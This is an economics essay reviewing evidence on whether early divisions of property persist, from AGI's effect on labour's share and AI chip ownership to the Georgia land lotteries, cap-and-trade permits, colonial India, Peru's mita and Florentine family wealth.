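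They expect much the same between countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up by giving their workers better equipment, but that stops working when labour is no longer scarce. Relative incomes would then stay roughly proportional to each country's initial capital per person. Oil or minerals might help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so even owning all of them would not make the poorest countries rich compared with the others.

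Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that capital's share can rise a long way without approaching 100%, and might stop at 70% or 80%. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. Unlimited growth requires the return on another machine to exceed depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting, no matter how many machines there are. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the return must stay above 33% for ever. Fast progress makes this condition harder to meet because it makes existing machines obsolete sooner.

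Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers as long as labour still matters. If savers' after-tax return is lower than they require, they will save less, leaving fewer machines and lower wages. International coordination would stop capital moving abroad but would not make anyone save.

His objection works better against the prediction that a few people will own everything than against the weaker claim that early holdings will matter more. Wages are how most people without wealth acquire some. Suppose that all wealth is worth five years of income, that workers save a tenth of their wages, and that old and new fortunes otherwise grow at the same rate. The savings of newcomers then gradually dilute existing fortunes:

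| Labour's share of income | New savings from wages each year, as a share of all wealth | Share left to today's fortunes after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 45% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 90% |

The other numbers would not stay fixed in reality, but old fortunes could last much longer than they do now even if labour's share never reached zero.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, does predict that it approaches zero. He assumes that AGI can do all work given enough compute and that total compute, Q, grows without limit. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or food. Computers eventually do all bottleneck work, though perhaps not all hospitality or live performance. If all work is of the bottleneck kind, output becomes

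Y = A(Q + H),

where H is the compute needed to replace everyone's labour and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker then earns the value of the compute that he or she saves. Labour's share is H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows.

Restrepo shows that total wages stay at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as much as they did before. This holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If AI companies bid up the price of land or energy, people in the zone might not be able to afford them.

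Labour's share of income might also take a while to collapse. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and, based on a 2023 estimate, that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of those computers. If compute doubled every year, it would take 16 to 23 years to match the brains, and labour would still earn half of all income at that point. Replacing a person may take much less compute than running a brain, in which case the change would come sooner.

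*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) looks only as far as 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share falls from 60% to 45%. For every $100 of output without AI there would be $132, of which workers would get about $59 instead of $60 and owners of capital about $73 instead of $40. Owners of capital would therefore take essentially the whole gain. Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to this scenario and leave out rapid progress in robotics.

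They add that this would not last in standard models. People can always build more machines, so high returns attract investment until returns fall back to normal and the gains go to wages. Trammell and Patel expect this correction to fail. Even if it works, a few years in which nearly all new income goes to capital could change who owns what for a long time.

People might continue to pay for human work because they like it to be human. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by Trammell, gives an example in which someone's enjoyment is

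u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ),

where K is the quantity of goods that machines make and L the quantity that people make. Machines can provide ten-elevenths of everything worth having. But once they have made enough, another doubling of K adds almost nothing, while L remains scarce. Spending shifts to concerts and sports, and labour's share rises towards 100%.

Trammell doubts that this will happen. Beaches and historical artefacts are scarce too, and countries may always want more weapons than their rivals. Total utilitarians could always use more machines to create more happy minds. People also have limited time for concerts, and may prefer whatever entertainment a superintelligence can devise. Above all, companies keep inventing new products. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth now, because rivals kept introducing different drinks.

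People could live well even if labour's share of income fell. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) points out that if AI produces annual growth of 5%, 10% or 15%, compensating those who lose out would be surprisingly affordable, even if AI displaced a great many workers. This is reassuring about incomes but less so about control of the long-run future, since people could receive generous payments while owning almost none of the capital.

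### Who owns the chips

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone has about 25% of the compute that chipmakers have sold since 2022, and that about three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself.

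The national figures are less certain than the company ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has a category for chips sold to companies based in China but leaves out smuggled chips. It also records who owns the chips but not where they are. An American company may put a data centre in the Gulf, where the local government could tax it or shut it down.

Owning chips is also different from using them. As of early 2026, OpenAI rented the vast majority of its chips, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented the vast majority of its own, mainly from Amazon and Google. A developer with the best model might therefore have little claim to the hardware once its contracts end. Epoch AI began tracking chip use separately for this reason (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). It estimated in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, though the leading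 developers' share is growing.

Companies belong to their shareholders. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded stock held by American households, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%, according to 2023 figures that Trammell and Patel cite. If American households owned all the shares of the five big companies in these proportions, the richest 1% would own about 38% of the world's AI compute, and the poorer half would own less than 1%. The true figures differ because some shareholders are foreign and some founders have large stakes, but the rough picture is probably right.

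Ownership of private AI companies is narrower still. Trammell and Patel observed that at the end of 2025, the Sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's xAI, but Americans could not do so through an ordinary retirement account. A stock market listing lets more people buy shares, but only after the founders and early investors have made their gains. The owners of AI companies may not be the main winners, just as the people who shipped goods by rail gained more wealth from railways than the owners did.

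Chips are a poor way to store wealth. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that chips lose 30% of their value a year, or about half in two years and 97% in ten. An owner who wants to keep a constant share of the world's compute has to replace old chips and expand as fast as everyone else. If a company with 25% of the world's compute stopped buying chips while the world total doubled every year, it would have about 3% after three years, even if none of its chips broke. The industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year by Epoch AI's figures, so staying in the lead is expensive.

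So far the largest owners of compute have paid for enough growth to increase their share. The top five companies' share rose from 63% to 71% in seven quarters. The ratio of their compute to everyone else's therefore grew by a factor of 1.44, which means their compute grew about 21 percentage points a year faster. If that continued for another ten years, they would have about 95%. But Epoch AI picked today's five largest owners and looked back, and companies that are large now are likely to have grown quickly. The group's total also doesn't show whether companies changed rank within it. A fairer test would track the companies that led several years ago, but Epoch AI's data from before 2023 are too thin for that.

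## Experiments and lotteries that assigned property at random

If the companies that own most AI chips today still dominate their industry in thirty years, it will be hard to tell whether their early holdings were the reason. They may simply be well run, and might have done just as well from a smaller start. The same problem arises with families and countries, because whoever gets property first usually has other advantages too. Random assignment avoids this problem. If a lottery decides who receives land, winners and losers will otherwise be alike on average, so a later difference between large groups of them is probably due to the land.

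One of the largest draws of this kind took place in the American state of Georgia. In the 1790s, land companies bribed a majority of the state's legislature to let them sell vast areas of its western frontier, and the scandal troubled Georgian politics for decades. The state then chose a method that was hard to corrupt. In eight lotteries during the first third of the nineteenth century, it gave white settlers more than two-thirds of its territory, most of it taken from the Creeks and the Cherokees. Before each draw, surveyors divided the land into a grid of equal parcels. Officials filled one barrel with names and another with parcel numbers and blank slips, then drew from both. Winners could sell their land immediately, without ever seeing it.

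### Boundaries that outlasted owners

*Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2012) studies how long the original parcels affected Georgia's farms. The state assigned parcels to people at random, but it chose the parcel size for each area it opened. Parcels were 490 acres in the swampy southeast, 40 acres where people expected to find gold, and between 160 and 250 acres in most other places. Poor land might have ended up in large farms anyway, so farm sizes could match parcel sizes without the parcels being the cause.

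To deal with this, Bleakley and Ferrie looked at counties within 200 kilometres of the lottery land, where settlers had claimed or bought land gradually. They gave each county an imaginary parcel size, copied from the nearest lottery land. If soil and climate explained everything, the imaginary parcels should predict farm sizes as well as the real ones did. After the Civil War the imaginary parcels predicted almost nothing, while the real ones still predicted a great deal:

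| Census year | Extra acres in the average farm for each extra acre in the original parcel |
|---|---|
| 1850 | About 1 |
| 1880 | About 1 |
| 1900 | About 0.5 |
| 1930 | About 0.1 |
| 1970 | About 0 |

The comparison with neighbouring counties is less reliable for the period before the Civil War, but tax records from individual districts support the same conclusion. One small district in Thomas County straddled the line between 490-acre and 250-acre parcels. About four in ten parcels on each side were still exactly their original size 34 years after the draw.

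Most of the original winners had sold their land or never moved to it. Bleakley and Ferrie cite an estimate that in four counties allotted by lottery in the 1820s, only 12% of landowners had won the parcel they occupied. Land therefore changed hands easily, but a sale usually left the parcel's boundaries unchanged.

Changing the boundaries was much harder, because a farm works best as one piece of land and the neighbours already owned everything around it. Suppose two adjoining farms are each 10 acres too small, and a farm's yearly loss in dollars is the square of its shortfall in acres, so each loses $100. If one sells 10 acres to the other, the buyer's $100 loss disappears but the seller's loss rises by $300 to $400, so no price would suit both. Where the best farm size had doubled or tripled, several neighbours had to agree on who would buy out the rest, and any of them could hold out.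 Some owners had abandoned their farms after a bad year, and nobody could find them to make an offer.

Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that badly sized farms lowered land values in the lottery area by about 20% in the late nineteenth century, though different versions of the calculation give 11% to 22%. They assume that farms in the neighbouring counties were roughly the right size, which may not be quite true, but figures for 1930 support their estimate. Where 40-acre parcels had met 160-acre parcels, farm sizes and land values still changed abruptly at the old line. At the edge of the 490-acre area, both had converged.

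By 1920 the loss was only a few percent, and the grid's influence vanished about 150 years after the draws. Trade eventually undid the original parcelling, as the Coase theorem suggests it should when transaction costs are low enough, but this took five or six generations. The timing also counts against lock-in. MacAskill's argument for permanent ownership requires the yearly chance of change to fall over time, but in Georgia almost nothing changed for the first 50 to 80 years. The grid's influence then shrank by around 3% or 4% a year until 1900 and around 5% a year until 1930.

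Some of the neighbouring states also had rectangular grids, but Alabama and Florida sold their land over decades. In the townships closest to Georgia, buyers had taken no more than two-fifths of the land they would eventually buy by the end of the first twenty years, so early farmers could expand onto land that nobody owned yet. Bleakley and Ferrie get similar results whichever neighbouring state they leave out, so they blame the decision to hand out everything at once more than the grid. This is a reason to be wary of dividing all of a new resource at the start, at least when nobody knows what size of holding will be useful later.

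### What the winners' grandchildren had

Bleakley and Ferrie (2010), in *Shocking Behavior*, followed the families of men who entered the last lottery, in 1832, for almost fifty years. Nearly every adult white man in Georgia entered. Men who had lived in the state for three years got one draw, or two if they had a wife or young children, and there were about 85,000 slips for 18,309 parcels of 160 acres. No full list of entrants survives, so Bleakley and Ferrie searched the 1850 census for men whose children's ages and birthplaces showed that the family had been living in Georgia just before the draw. They found 14,306 and matched them against a published list of winners.

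In 1850, eighteen years after the draw, winners were still on average $748 richer than losers, about what an unskilled labourer earned in five years. Some of this wealth was in slaves, and by 1840 winners were already 50% more likely than losers to own at least one.

Winning the lottery brought the winners' children little detectable benefit. Winners had slightly more children than losers but were no more likely to send them to school. Their sons were no richer in 1860 or 1870, and in 1880 they were no more literate and had no better jobs. The grandchildren were no more literate either, and if anything were slightly less likely to be at school. Emancipation, which wiped out slave wealth between 1860 and 1870, cannot fully explain the lack of a wealth gap, because winners' sons were already no richer than losers' sons in 1860.

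Wiley Webb, a poor and illiterate farmer who made chairs and spinning wheels, won a lot in a separate draw for gold-mining land. He auctioned it within days for $10,000 and announced that he would educate his children. A contemporary who met him five or six years later reported that he was doing so. Webb seems to have done what an economist might have expected, but the averages suggest that few other winners did the same. Few of them had won nearly as much, however.

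The 1870 figures do not firmly rule out a gain in the sons' wealth as small as $140, which is about what each child would have received if a winner had divided his prize equally among his children. If each share had grown at much more than 3% a year, though, the gap should have been visible. Part of the money may therefore have survived in shares too small to detect, but Bleakley and Ferrie can reject the idea that a windfall sets a family on a permanently higher path.

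Among these same Georgians, a father with twice as much wealth in 1850 had a son who was roughly 10% to 20% richer in 1870, and richer fathers also had better-educated children. Wealth won in the lottery had no such effect, so Bleakley and Ferrie think that rich families mostly passed on something other than money, such as skills, habits or connections. Without the lottery, a historian would probably have concluded that the money was responsible. If Bleakley and Ferrie are right, the same families staying rich for centuries is weak evidence that an early allocation of property lasts.

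Other windfalls have had different effects. Villarreal (2025) studied Creek Freedmen, Black landholders in Oklahoma, some of whom happened to have oil under their land. Young people in the families with oil stayed in school longer and worked less. The effect on their education lasted, but the effect on what they owned was modest. In another study of oil, *The Long Run Effects of Parental Wealth Shocks on Children* (2024), the children of homesteaders with oil got no more education than others but were three percentage points more likely to live in a city. Perhaps a windfall does more for education in families that poverty or discrimination has kept out of school, but two cases are not enough to tell.

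The size of a parcel thus mattered for far longer than the money from winning one. A family can spend its money, lose it or split it among heirs without asking anyone, but a boundary moves only if the people on both sides agree. The owner of a star system could likewise sell or divide it at will. But if later generations wanted to combine thousands of systems, they might face the same trouble as Georgia's farmers.

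### Permits to pollute

A pollution permit is much easier to trade than a farm because permits are interchangeable, while a farm's value can depend on who owns the land next to it. In 1994, regulators in the Los Angeles area gave several hundred facilities free permits, each allowing one pound of nitrogen oxide emissions within a single year. Facilities could buy and sell permits, and brokers charged roughly 1% to 3% of the value of a trade.

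Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, found that facilities with a 10% larger permit allocation had 4% to 5% higher emissions. Regulators had deliberately given more permits to facilities that would find it expensive to cut pollution, and those facilities would probably have polluted more in any case. The correlation therefore doesn't by itself show that trade failed to undo the initial allocation.

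Fowlie and Perloff could separate the two explanations because regulators had randomly assigned some facilities a permit year that began in January and others one that began in July. The regulators did this to stop every company rushing to buy permits in the same month. Allocations shrank at the start of each permit year, so from January to June a July facility still had its old, larger allocation, about 13% more permits than it would have had on the January schedule. (J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, a summary of the final published study, puts the difference at 15%.) If the initial allocation affected pollution, July facilities should have polluted more in those months, but Fowlie and Perloff found no detectable difference.

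This test is narrow because the draw shifted the timing of permits by six months without changing how many a facility received over the whole programme. Facilities could also use a year's permits at any time in that year, so some might have smoothed out the difference without trading. J-PAL notes that the margins of error are too wide to rule out every economically important effect. Fowlie and Perloff say they cannot tell whether companies that expected more permits over the long run made different long-run decisions.

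Europe provides stronger variation because power companies there lost free carbon permits after a policy change, though this loss was not random either. Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, found that the companies bought more permits and that their overall emissions did not depend on how many free permits they had received, with signs that small emitters were an exception. *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)* (2024) mostly confirmed the overall result but mostly did not confirm the exception. Most of the estimates changed sign when the replicators redefined which companies the policy had affected.

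As with the farmer's riverside site, free permits still made their first owners richer, and these studies leave open what became of that wealth.

### Mugs

Economists have also handed out property at random in classrooms, where they can make trading almost effortless. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, gave a $6 coffee mug to every other student in a class of 44 at Cornell University. The owners then marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy. The experimenters found the price that balanced supply and demand and announced the number of trades.

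The 22 students who liked the mugs most should have ended up with them. Since seating had nothing to do with taste, about half of those students would have started without a mug, so about 11 mugs should have changed hands. The students had already traded tokens under the same rules. The experimenters would redeem each token for cash, and the amount varied from student to student. After the mugs, the students traded boxed pens.

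| Object | Predicted trades in each round | Actual trades, round by round |
|---|---|---|
| Cash tokens | 11 | 12, 11, 10 |
| Mugs | 11 | 4, 1, 2, 2 |
| Pens | 11 | 4, 5, 4, 5 |

The typical mug owner wanted $5.25, while the typical buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. Across four such experiments, students made only 31% of the predicted trades in ordinary goods. The tokens traded as predicted, so confusion about the rules and the effort of trading could not explain the missing trades. Kahneman and colleagues attribute them to the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. They think it arises because giving up a mug feels like a loss, and people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

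This suggests that first owners may keep things that others want more, even when trading is free. The students showed no sign of learning over four or five rounds, but those rounds all took place in a single class. People with long trading experience seem to behave differently. List (2003), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, observed people in two real marketplaces and found that those with more experience behaved more as standard theory predicts.

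People who are less attached to their possessions may be more likely to become traders, so List (2011) later gave people market experience in an experiment. He found that experience alone could remove the endowment effect. PsyPost describes a similar experiment in which novices given incentives to trade on eBay for two months became less attached to what they owned. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, suspect that inexperienced people are unsure mainly about trading itself and less about which object they prefer.

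The endowment effect is probably a minor obstacle for large holdings. Investment funds buy things to resell them, and Kahneman and colleagues expect no effect in such cases. The effect could matter more if every person on Earth received an equal share of space, because nobody would have sold anything like it before. Many people might then refuse offers that they would later regret refusing, though their reluctance would also protect those who would otherwise sell too cheaply.

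### Prizes too small to change the rules

A winner in the 1832 lottery owned one of 18,309 parcels. He could sell it at the going price and invest elsewhere, and the son of a man who lost could work, save and buy a farm. Someone who owned a third of all the resources within humanity's reach would face much less competition from other people's savings, especially if AI had made wages unimportant.

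Large holders can also influence the market they trade in by using permits for something other than covering their own pollution. Fowlie and Perloff left 27 electricity generators out of their main analysis for this reason. Other economists had found strong evidence that some of these companies used their permit purchases to push up California's electricity prices in 2000 and 2001, and regulators eventually removed generators from the permit market. Including the generators does not change Fowlie and Perloff's result.

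The largest owners may be able to change the law. If one man had won every parcel in the main draw of 1832, he would have had nearly three million acres. The companies of the 1790s had bribed most of Georgia's legislature to get land on that scale. The lotteries offered small parcels, so there was comparatively little to steal at any one step, as Bleakley and Ferrie note. The evidence from lotteries therefore comes from prizes too small to be worth corrupting a government for, and from a government that stayed in control throughout.

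Comparing winners with losers also misses any effect the lotteries had on both groups. If the lotteries had made Georgia as a whole more equal, or more violent, that change would have affected winners and losers equally, so the comparison would not have shown it. The study of parcel sizes avoids some of this problem by comparing places, but all those places were in one country with similar laws. The same method can't measure the effects of dividing the whole world's resources, because there is no other world to use as a comparison.

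Georgia's government made the most important decision about the land before the lottery, when it chose to take it from the Cherokees. Chance determined only which white men would get it. The Cherokees fought their eviction in court until 1838 and lost. They never got northwest Georgia back, while the lottery winners' sons were soon no richer than anyone else's.

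## Historical studies of land and family wealth

Few governments have handed out property by lottery, so most evidence about how long early divisions last comes from places where conquest, policy and inheritance decided who held what. In what they call persistence studies, economists compare places or families that started out differently and look for a difference generations later. Without a random draw, they need some other reason to think that the places or families were otherwise alike. Studies of places often compare farms on either side of an old administrative boundary, because the soil and weather are usually similar on both sides. Studies of families trace them through surnames or successive censuses.

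### Landlords in British India

Land tax made up 60% of the British government's revenue in India in 1841, and officials had to decide who would owe it. In some districts they made a landlord responsible for the tax from one or more villages. He could set the peasants' payments, evict those who did not pay and keep whatever was left after paying the British. He could also sell or bequeath these rights. In other districts the British collected the tax from a body representing the village or from each cultivator, who received a legal record of his rights.

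*History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Banerjee and Iyer, 2005) compared 166 Indian districts after independence. Wheat yields were 23% higher and infant mortality was 40% lower in districts where landlords had not collected the land tax under British rule than in districts where they had.

Banerjee and Iyer argue that the British choice between landlords and cultivators often depended on the opinions of particular officials. In Madras, the Board of Revenue wanted landlords and Sir Thomas Munro wanted to tax cultivators directly, and each side claimed that its system was the ancient custom. Munro travelled to London and persuaded the East India Company's directors, who ordered his system for the whole province after 1820. Districts that the British took over in the next few decades mostly followed this precedent, until a revolt in 1857 convinced officials that they needed landlords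 as allies. Because the British might still have chosen landlords for places that were already worse, Banerjee and Iyer used the date of takeover to isolate differences in the tax system that had nothing to do with the quality of the land. Landlord districts still did worse, both in this analysis and in a comparison of 35 districts along the borders between the two systems.

The landlords did not keep their property. Several states abolished landlords in the early 1950s, and the states where they had been strongest passed an average of 6.5 land reforms between 1957 and 1992, compared with 3.5 in other states. By 1987, consumption was more equal in the old landlord districts than in the others. The old landlord districts still had more very small farms, but Banerjee and Iyer calculate that this could explain the gap in yields only if small farms were about an eighth as productive as larger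 ones, which is implausible.

The gap in yields nevertheless grew after the landlords had gone:

| Crop | Advantage of districts without landlords, 1956–65 | After 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 11% | 22% |
| Wheat | 16% | 31% |
| 15 major crops together | 7% | 22% |

The Green Revolution began in the mid-1960s, when new seeds became available and state governments began spending heavily in the countryside. After 1965, the landlord states spent 29 rupees per person on development and the others spent 49. Banerjee and Iyer suspect that politics explains the difference. In the old landlord areas, peasants who resented the rich may have put their effort into taking land from them, while farmers elsewhere could work together to demand schools and irrigation.

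Both the timing and the existence of the gap are disputed. According to *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India*, areas without landlords were already doing better before independence, which would make the Green Revolution less important. The result also depends on Banerjee and Iyer's classification of almost all of the Central Provinces as landlord territory. When the tax systems there are reclassified using archival records, the landlord districts' disadvantage after independence disappears.

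Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, kept the original classification and extended the data to 2011. The gap in irrigation had closed, the gap in fertiliser use had more than doubled, and crop yields were still about 20% higher in districts without landlords. But when they relied on the date of takeover, they no longer found a clear gap in rice or total yields.

Iyer and Weir also revisited Iyer's earlier finding that districts under direct British rule had fewer middle schools, health centres and roads than comparable districts under Indian princes. These gaps remained in 1991 but had closed by 2001. They credit programmes aimed at the places that had the least. India's irrigation programme also concentrated on areas that earlier projects had not reached, whereas fertiliser subsidies were open to every farmer and wealthier states received more of them. The effects of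 an old division may therefore last mainly where no government deliberately tries to remove them.

### Estates in Peru

From 1573 to 1812, Spanish authorities made more than 200 Indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, under a system called the mita. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts along a stretch of the mita's boundary where altitude, ethnic groups and earlier tax rates were similar on both sides. Households inside the old zone now consume about 25% less than those outside, and stunted growth among children is about 6 percentage points more common. Iyer and Weir cite a later study that found an equally large gap in consumption 20 years later.

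Part of Dell's explanation is landownership. Large estates, called haciendas, competed with the mines for workers, so the Spanish discouraged these estates inside the zone and protected communal land there. In 1689, the average district inside the zone had one hacienda, about 11 fewer than it would otherwise have had. In about 1845, the share of rural taxpayers living on haciendas was around 20 percentage points lower inside the zone. In 1940, the gap for the whole rural population was about 12 points, although that estimate is less certain.

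This difference in landholding lasted about 250 years, continuing after both the mita and Spanish rule had ended. In 1969 Peru's government ordered the haciendas completely dissolved, and by the end of the 1970s they were gone. But the roads that estate owners had lobbied the government to fund remained, and 40% of the districts outside the zone now have access by paved road, compared with 18% of those inside. Dell suggests that these roads help small farmers get their crops to market.

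Large landowners seem to have been bad for later development in India and good for it in Peru. Dell points out that the alternative to haciendas in Peru was insecure peasant landholding rather than secure small farms. After independence, Peru abolished communal ownership but gave peasants no enforceable titles. Aspiring landowners then took peasants' land through court procedures, cattle theft and violence, while established landowners outside the forced-labor (mita) zone kept their land and protected the people who worked for them.

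This complicates the idea that many holders are better than one, because dividing property widely may turn out worse than dividing it narrowly if only the narrow division would be enforced. A division is also hard to judge in advance, since an official in 1573 could hardly have foreseen that keeping estates out of a district would leave it with worse roads four centuries later.

### How a division can sustain itself

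Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, describes how wealth and political power can reinforce each other. People with more resources find it easier to organise, influence legislators or threaten violence, so they have power beyond what the law gives them. They can use this power to write economic rules that bring them still more resources, and use those resources to gain more influence. Acemoglu says this cycle can lock in a distribution of resources but need not.

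He also distinguishes institutions that survive in their original form from those that change along a path set by their starting point. Costa Rica and Guatemala once belonged to the same colonial kingdom, and both changed a great deal after independence. Guatemala became far more repressive, partly because the two began with different farm sizes and Indigenous populations. Similarly, in India the landlords went, but the places they had controlled continued to develop differently from other areas.

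Social historians have criticised the theory behind such accounts, especially the economist Douglass North's version. Congost, Gelman and Santos (2012), in *Property Rights in Land*, think it concentrates too much on states and elites. The same property law can work differently in two villages, depending on how people use or resist it. They also argue that if almost every society ends up under a self-serving elite whatever its history, this is a general tendency and not path dependence. In that case, a different first division might change which families are in the elite but little else.

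### When neighbours resemble each other

The economic historian Morgan Kelly made a more basic criticism in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Nearby places tend to be alike, so a hundred districts may contain much less information than a hundred unrelated cases. Suppose the districts form ten clusters, and those within each cluster are nearly identical. A researcher who treats all hundred as independent will think the estimate is about three times as precise as it is (√10 ≈ 3.2). A result that seems to be four standard errors from zero, which should happen by chance about once in 16,000 tries, would really be only 1.3 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance about once in five.

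Kelly replaced the real variables in more than two dozen published studies with maps of random noise in which nearby points had similar values. The noise often predicted modern outcomes about as well as the historical variable did.

Banerjee and Iyer's results are open to this criticism. Their margins of error account for similarities within a district from year to year, but not for similarities between neighboring districts. The tax systems also covered large blocks of districts. All 12 districts in Bihar had landlords, while all 15 in Karnataka had the individual system. When Banerjee and Iyer compare only districts in the same state, the advantage of having had no landlords falls by about half. Something else about the states could have been responsible, but we would also expect this drop if state spending caused the gap.

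Comparing close neighbours partly answers Kelly, because anything that changes gradually across a map should be almost the same on both sides of a boundary. Dell's study does this and also checks that the two sides were similar before the mita. But few places are close to any one boundary. Her figures for haciendas in 1689 come from only 74 districts, and her estimate for 1940 becomes smaller and much less certain when she adjusts for location more flexibly.

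Timing can help test explanations too. If poor soil explained India's gap, the gap should have existed before 1965, unless soil mattered only once the new seeds arrived. Economists can also calculate margins of error that account for similarities between nearby places, and a finding that still holds deserves more confidence.

The choice of which boundaries to study is harder to correct for. Researchers write about borders that still show up in modern data, but rarely about tax districts that left no trace. If Iyer had not revisited her own result, people might not have noticed that the effects of direct British rule had disappeared. Persistence studies may therefore show that some divisions had effects for centuries, but not how often this happens.

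### Florence after six centuries

The simplest model of family wealth assumes that children's wealth depends on their parents' wealth, with no separate effect from earlier ancestors. If the correlation between parents' and children's wealth is r, the correlation after n generations is rⁿ. A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.03 after five generations, while a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.33.

Measured wealth may understate how much families pass on, because it depends partly on luck. Suppose a family's underlying advantages, such as education and connections, have a correlation of 0.8 from one generation to the next, but luck reduces the correlation in measured wealth between parents and children to 0.5. Each further generation then multiplies the correlation in measured wealth by 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the correlation between grandparents and grandchildren is 0.4 rather than 0.25.

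| Generations | Approximate years | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | Advantages at 0.8, blurred by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 600 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

*Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) found that family wealth in Florence left a detectable trace after six centuries. If persistence from one generation to the next were only 0.5, no trace would be detectable after that long. The study matched surnames in a Florentine tax census of 1427 with the city's tax records for 2011. About 800 surnames appeared in both, belonging to some 52,000 modern taxpayers. People whose surnames were at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 now earn about 5% more than people whose surnames were at the 10th. For property wealth, the difference is 12%.

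Barone and Mocetti estimate an elasticity of 0.02 to 0.03 between family wealth in 1427 and today, which is a real but very weak link. At 0.03, a family 40 times as rich as another in 1427 would have descendants only about 12% richer today (40^0.03 ≈ 1.12). By a rough calculation from their figures, a surname's wealth in 1427 accounts for about 1% of the variation in wealth between surnames now.

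The elasticity for earnings is 0.04. If persistence were constant, it would have to be 0.85 per generation to leave that much after about 20 generations, much higher than most studies of parents and children find today. Barone and Mocetti suggest that mobility was far lower in the fifteenth century, and that grandparents may influence their grandchildren directly. Gregory Clark has used surnames from several countries to argue that status persists at a high and fairly constant rate. His critics reply that distinctive surnames often belong to particular ethnic groups, so he may have measured how slowly groups converge rather than families.

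A shared surname does not prove descent, since a modern Florentine may come from a family that moved to the city later. This probably makes the measured link weaker than the true one. When Barone and Mocetti randomly reassigned the modern surnames a million times, fewer than 1% of the reassignments produced a link as strong as the one in the actual data.

The missing families are a greater concern. More than half of the surnames from 1427 have no match, because the families died out or left, or because privacy rules hid surnames with five or fewer taxpayers. If families that lost their money were more likely to disappear, studying only the survivors would make fortunes seem more lasting than they were. Matched and unmatched surnames had roughly similar wealth in 1427, which is reassuring, but nobody knows how the missing families fared afterwards.

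It is also unclear how much of the link comes from property. Barone and Mocetti find that people were more likely to enter certain elite occupations if more of their ancestors had been in them. A family could therefore have passed on a profession such as law for centuries even if it lost all the property it owned in 1427.

### Families that lost their property

Studying rich families who lost their property helps to separate the effect of inherited property from the effects of everything else they passed on. Before the American Civil War, about half of all wealth in the South consisted of slaveholders' claims to own people. Emancipation ended those claims, almost always without compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white households there fell by 38% at the median and by 75% at the 90th percentile.

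Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, compared white Southern households that had been equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves, and used census records to follow their sons and grandsons. Families with more slaves lost more wealth, but by 1900 their sons had caught up with or overtaken the sons of comparable families. The final version (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) is a little more cautious, reporting that the sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900 and that the grandsons had completely converged by 1940.

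Ager and colleagues doubt that inherited business skill explains the recovery, because the comparison families had been just as rich and the pattern was similar in towns. They consider marriage a more likely explanation. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families that had lost less, and these connections could help them start businesses or find white-collar jobs.

These families had not lost everything, however. Most planters kept their land. Politicians had discussed giving it to the people the planters had enslaved, but by 1866 this was no longer a real possibility. The families also recovered only relative to other white Southerners. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, about a quarter of the fathers' losses persisted among their sons in 1900, and a tenth among their grandsons in 1940. Ager and colleagues attribute this mainly to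 the South's weaker economy.

China's Communist government took the old elite's property in the 1950s and tried to remove their advantages in education during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976. Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence through Revolutions*, found that these campaigns made people much more equal for a time. But people whose grandparents belonged to the old elite now earn 16% more than others, even though their families never got the estates back. Alesina and colleagues attribute this to skills and family networks that survived the revolutions.

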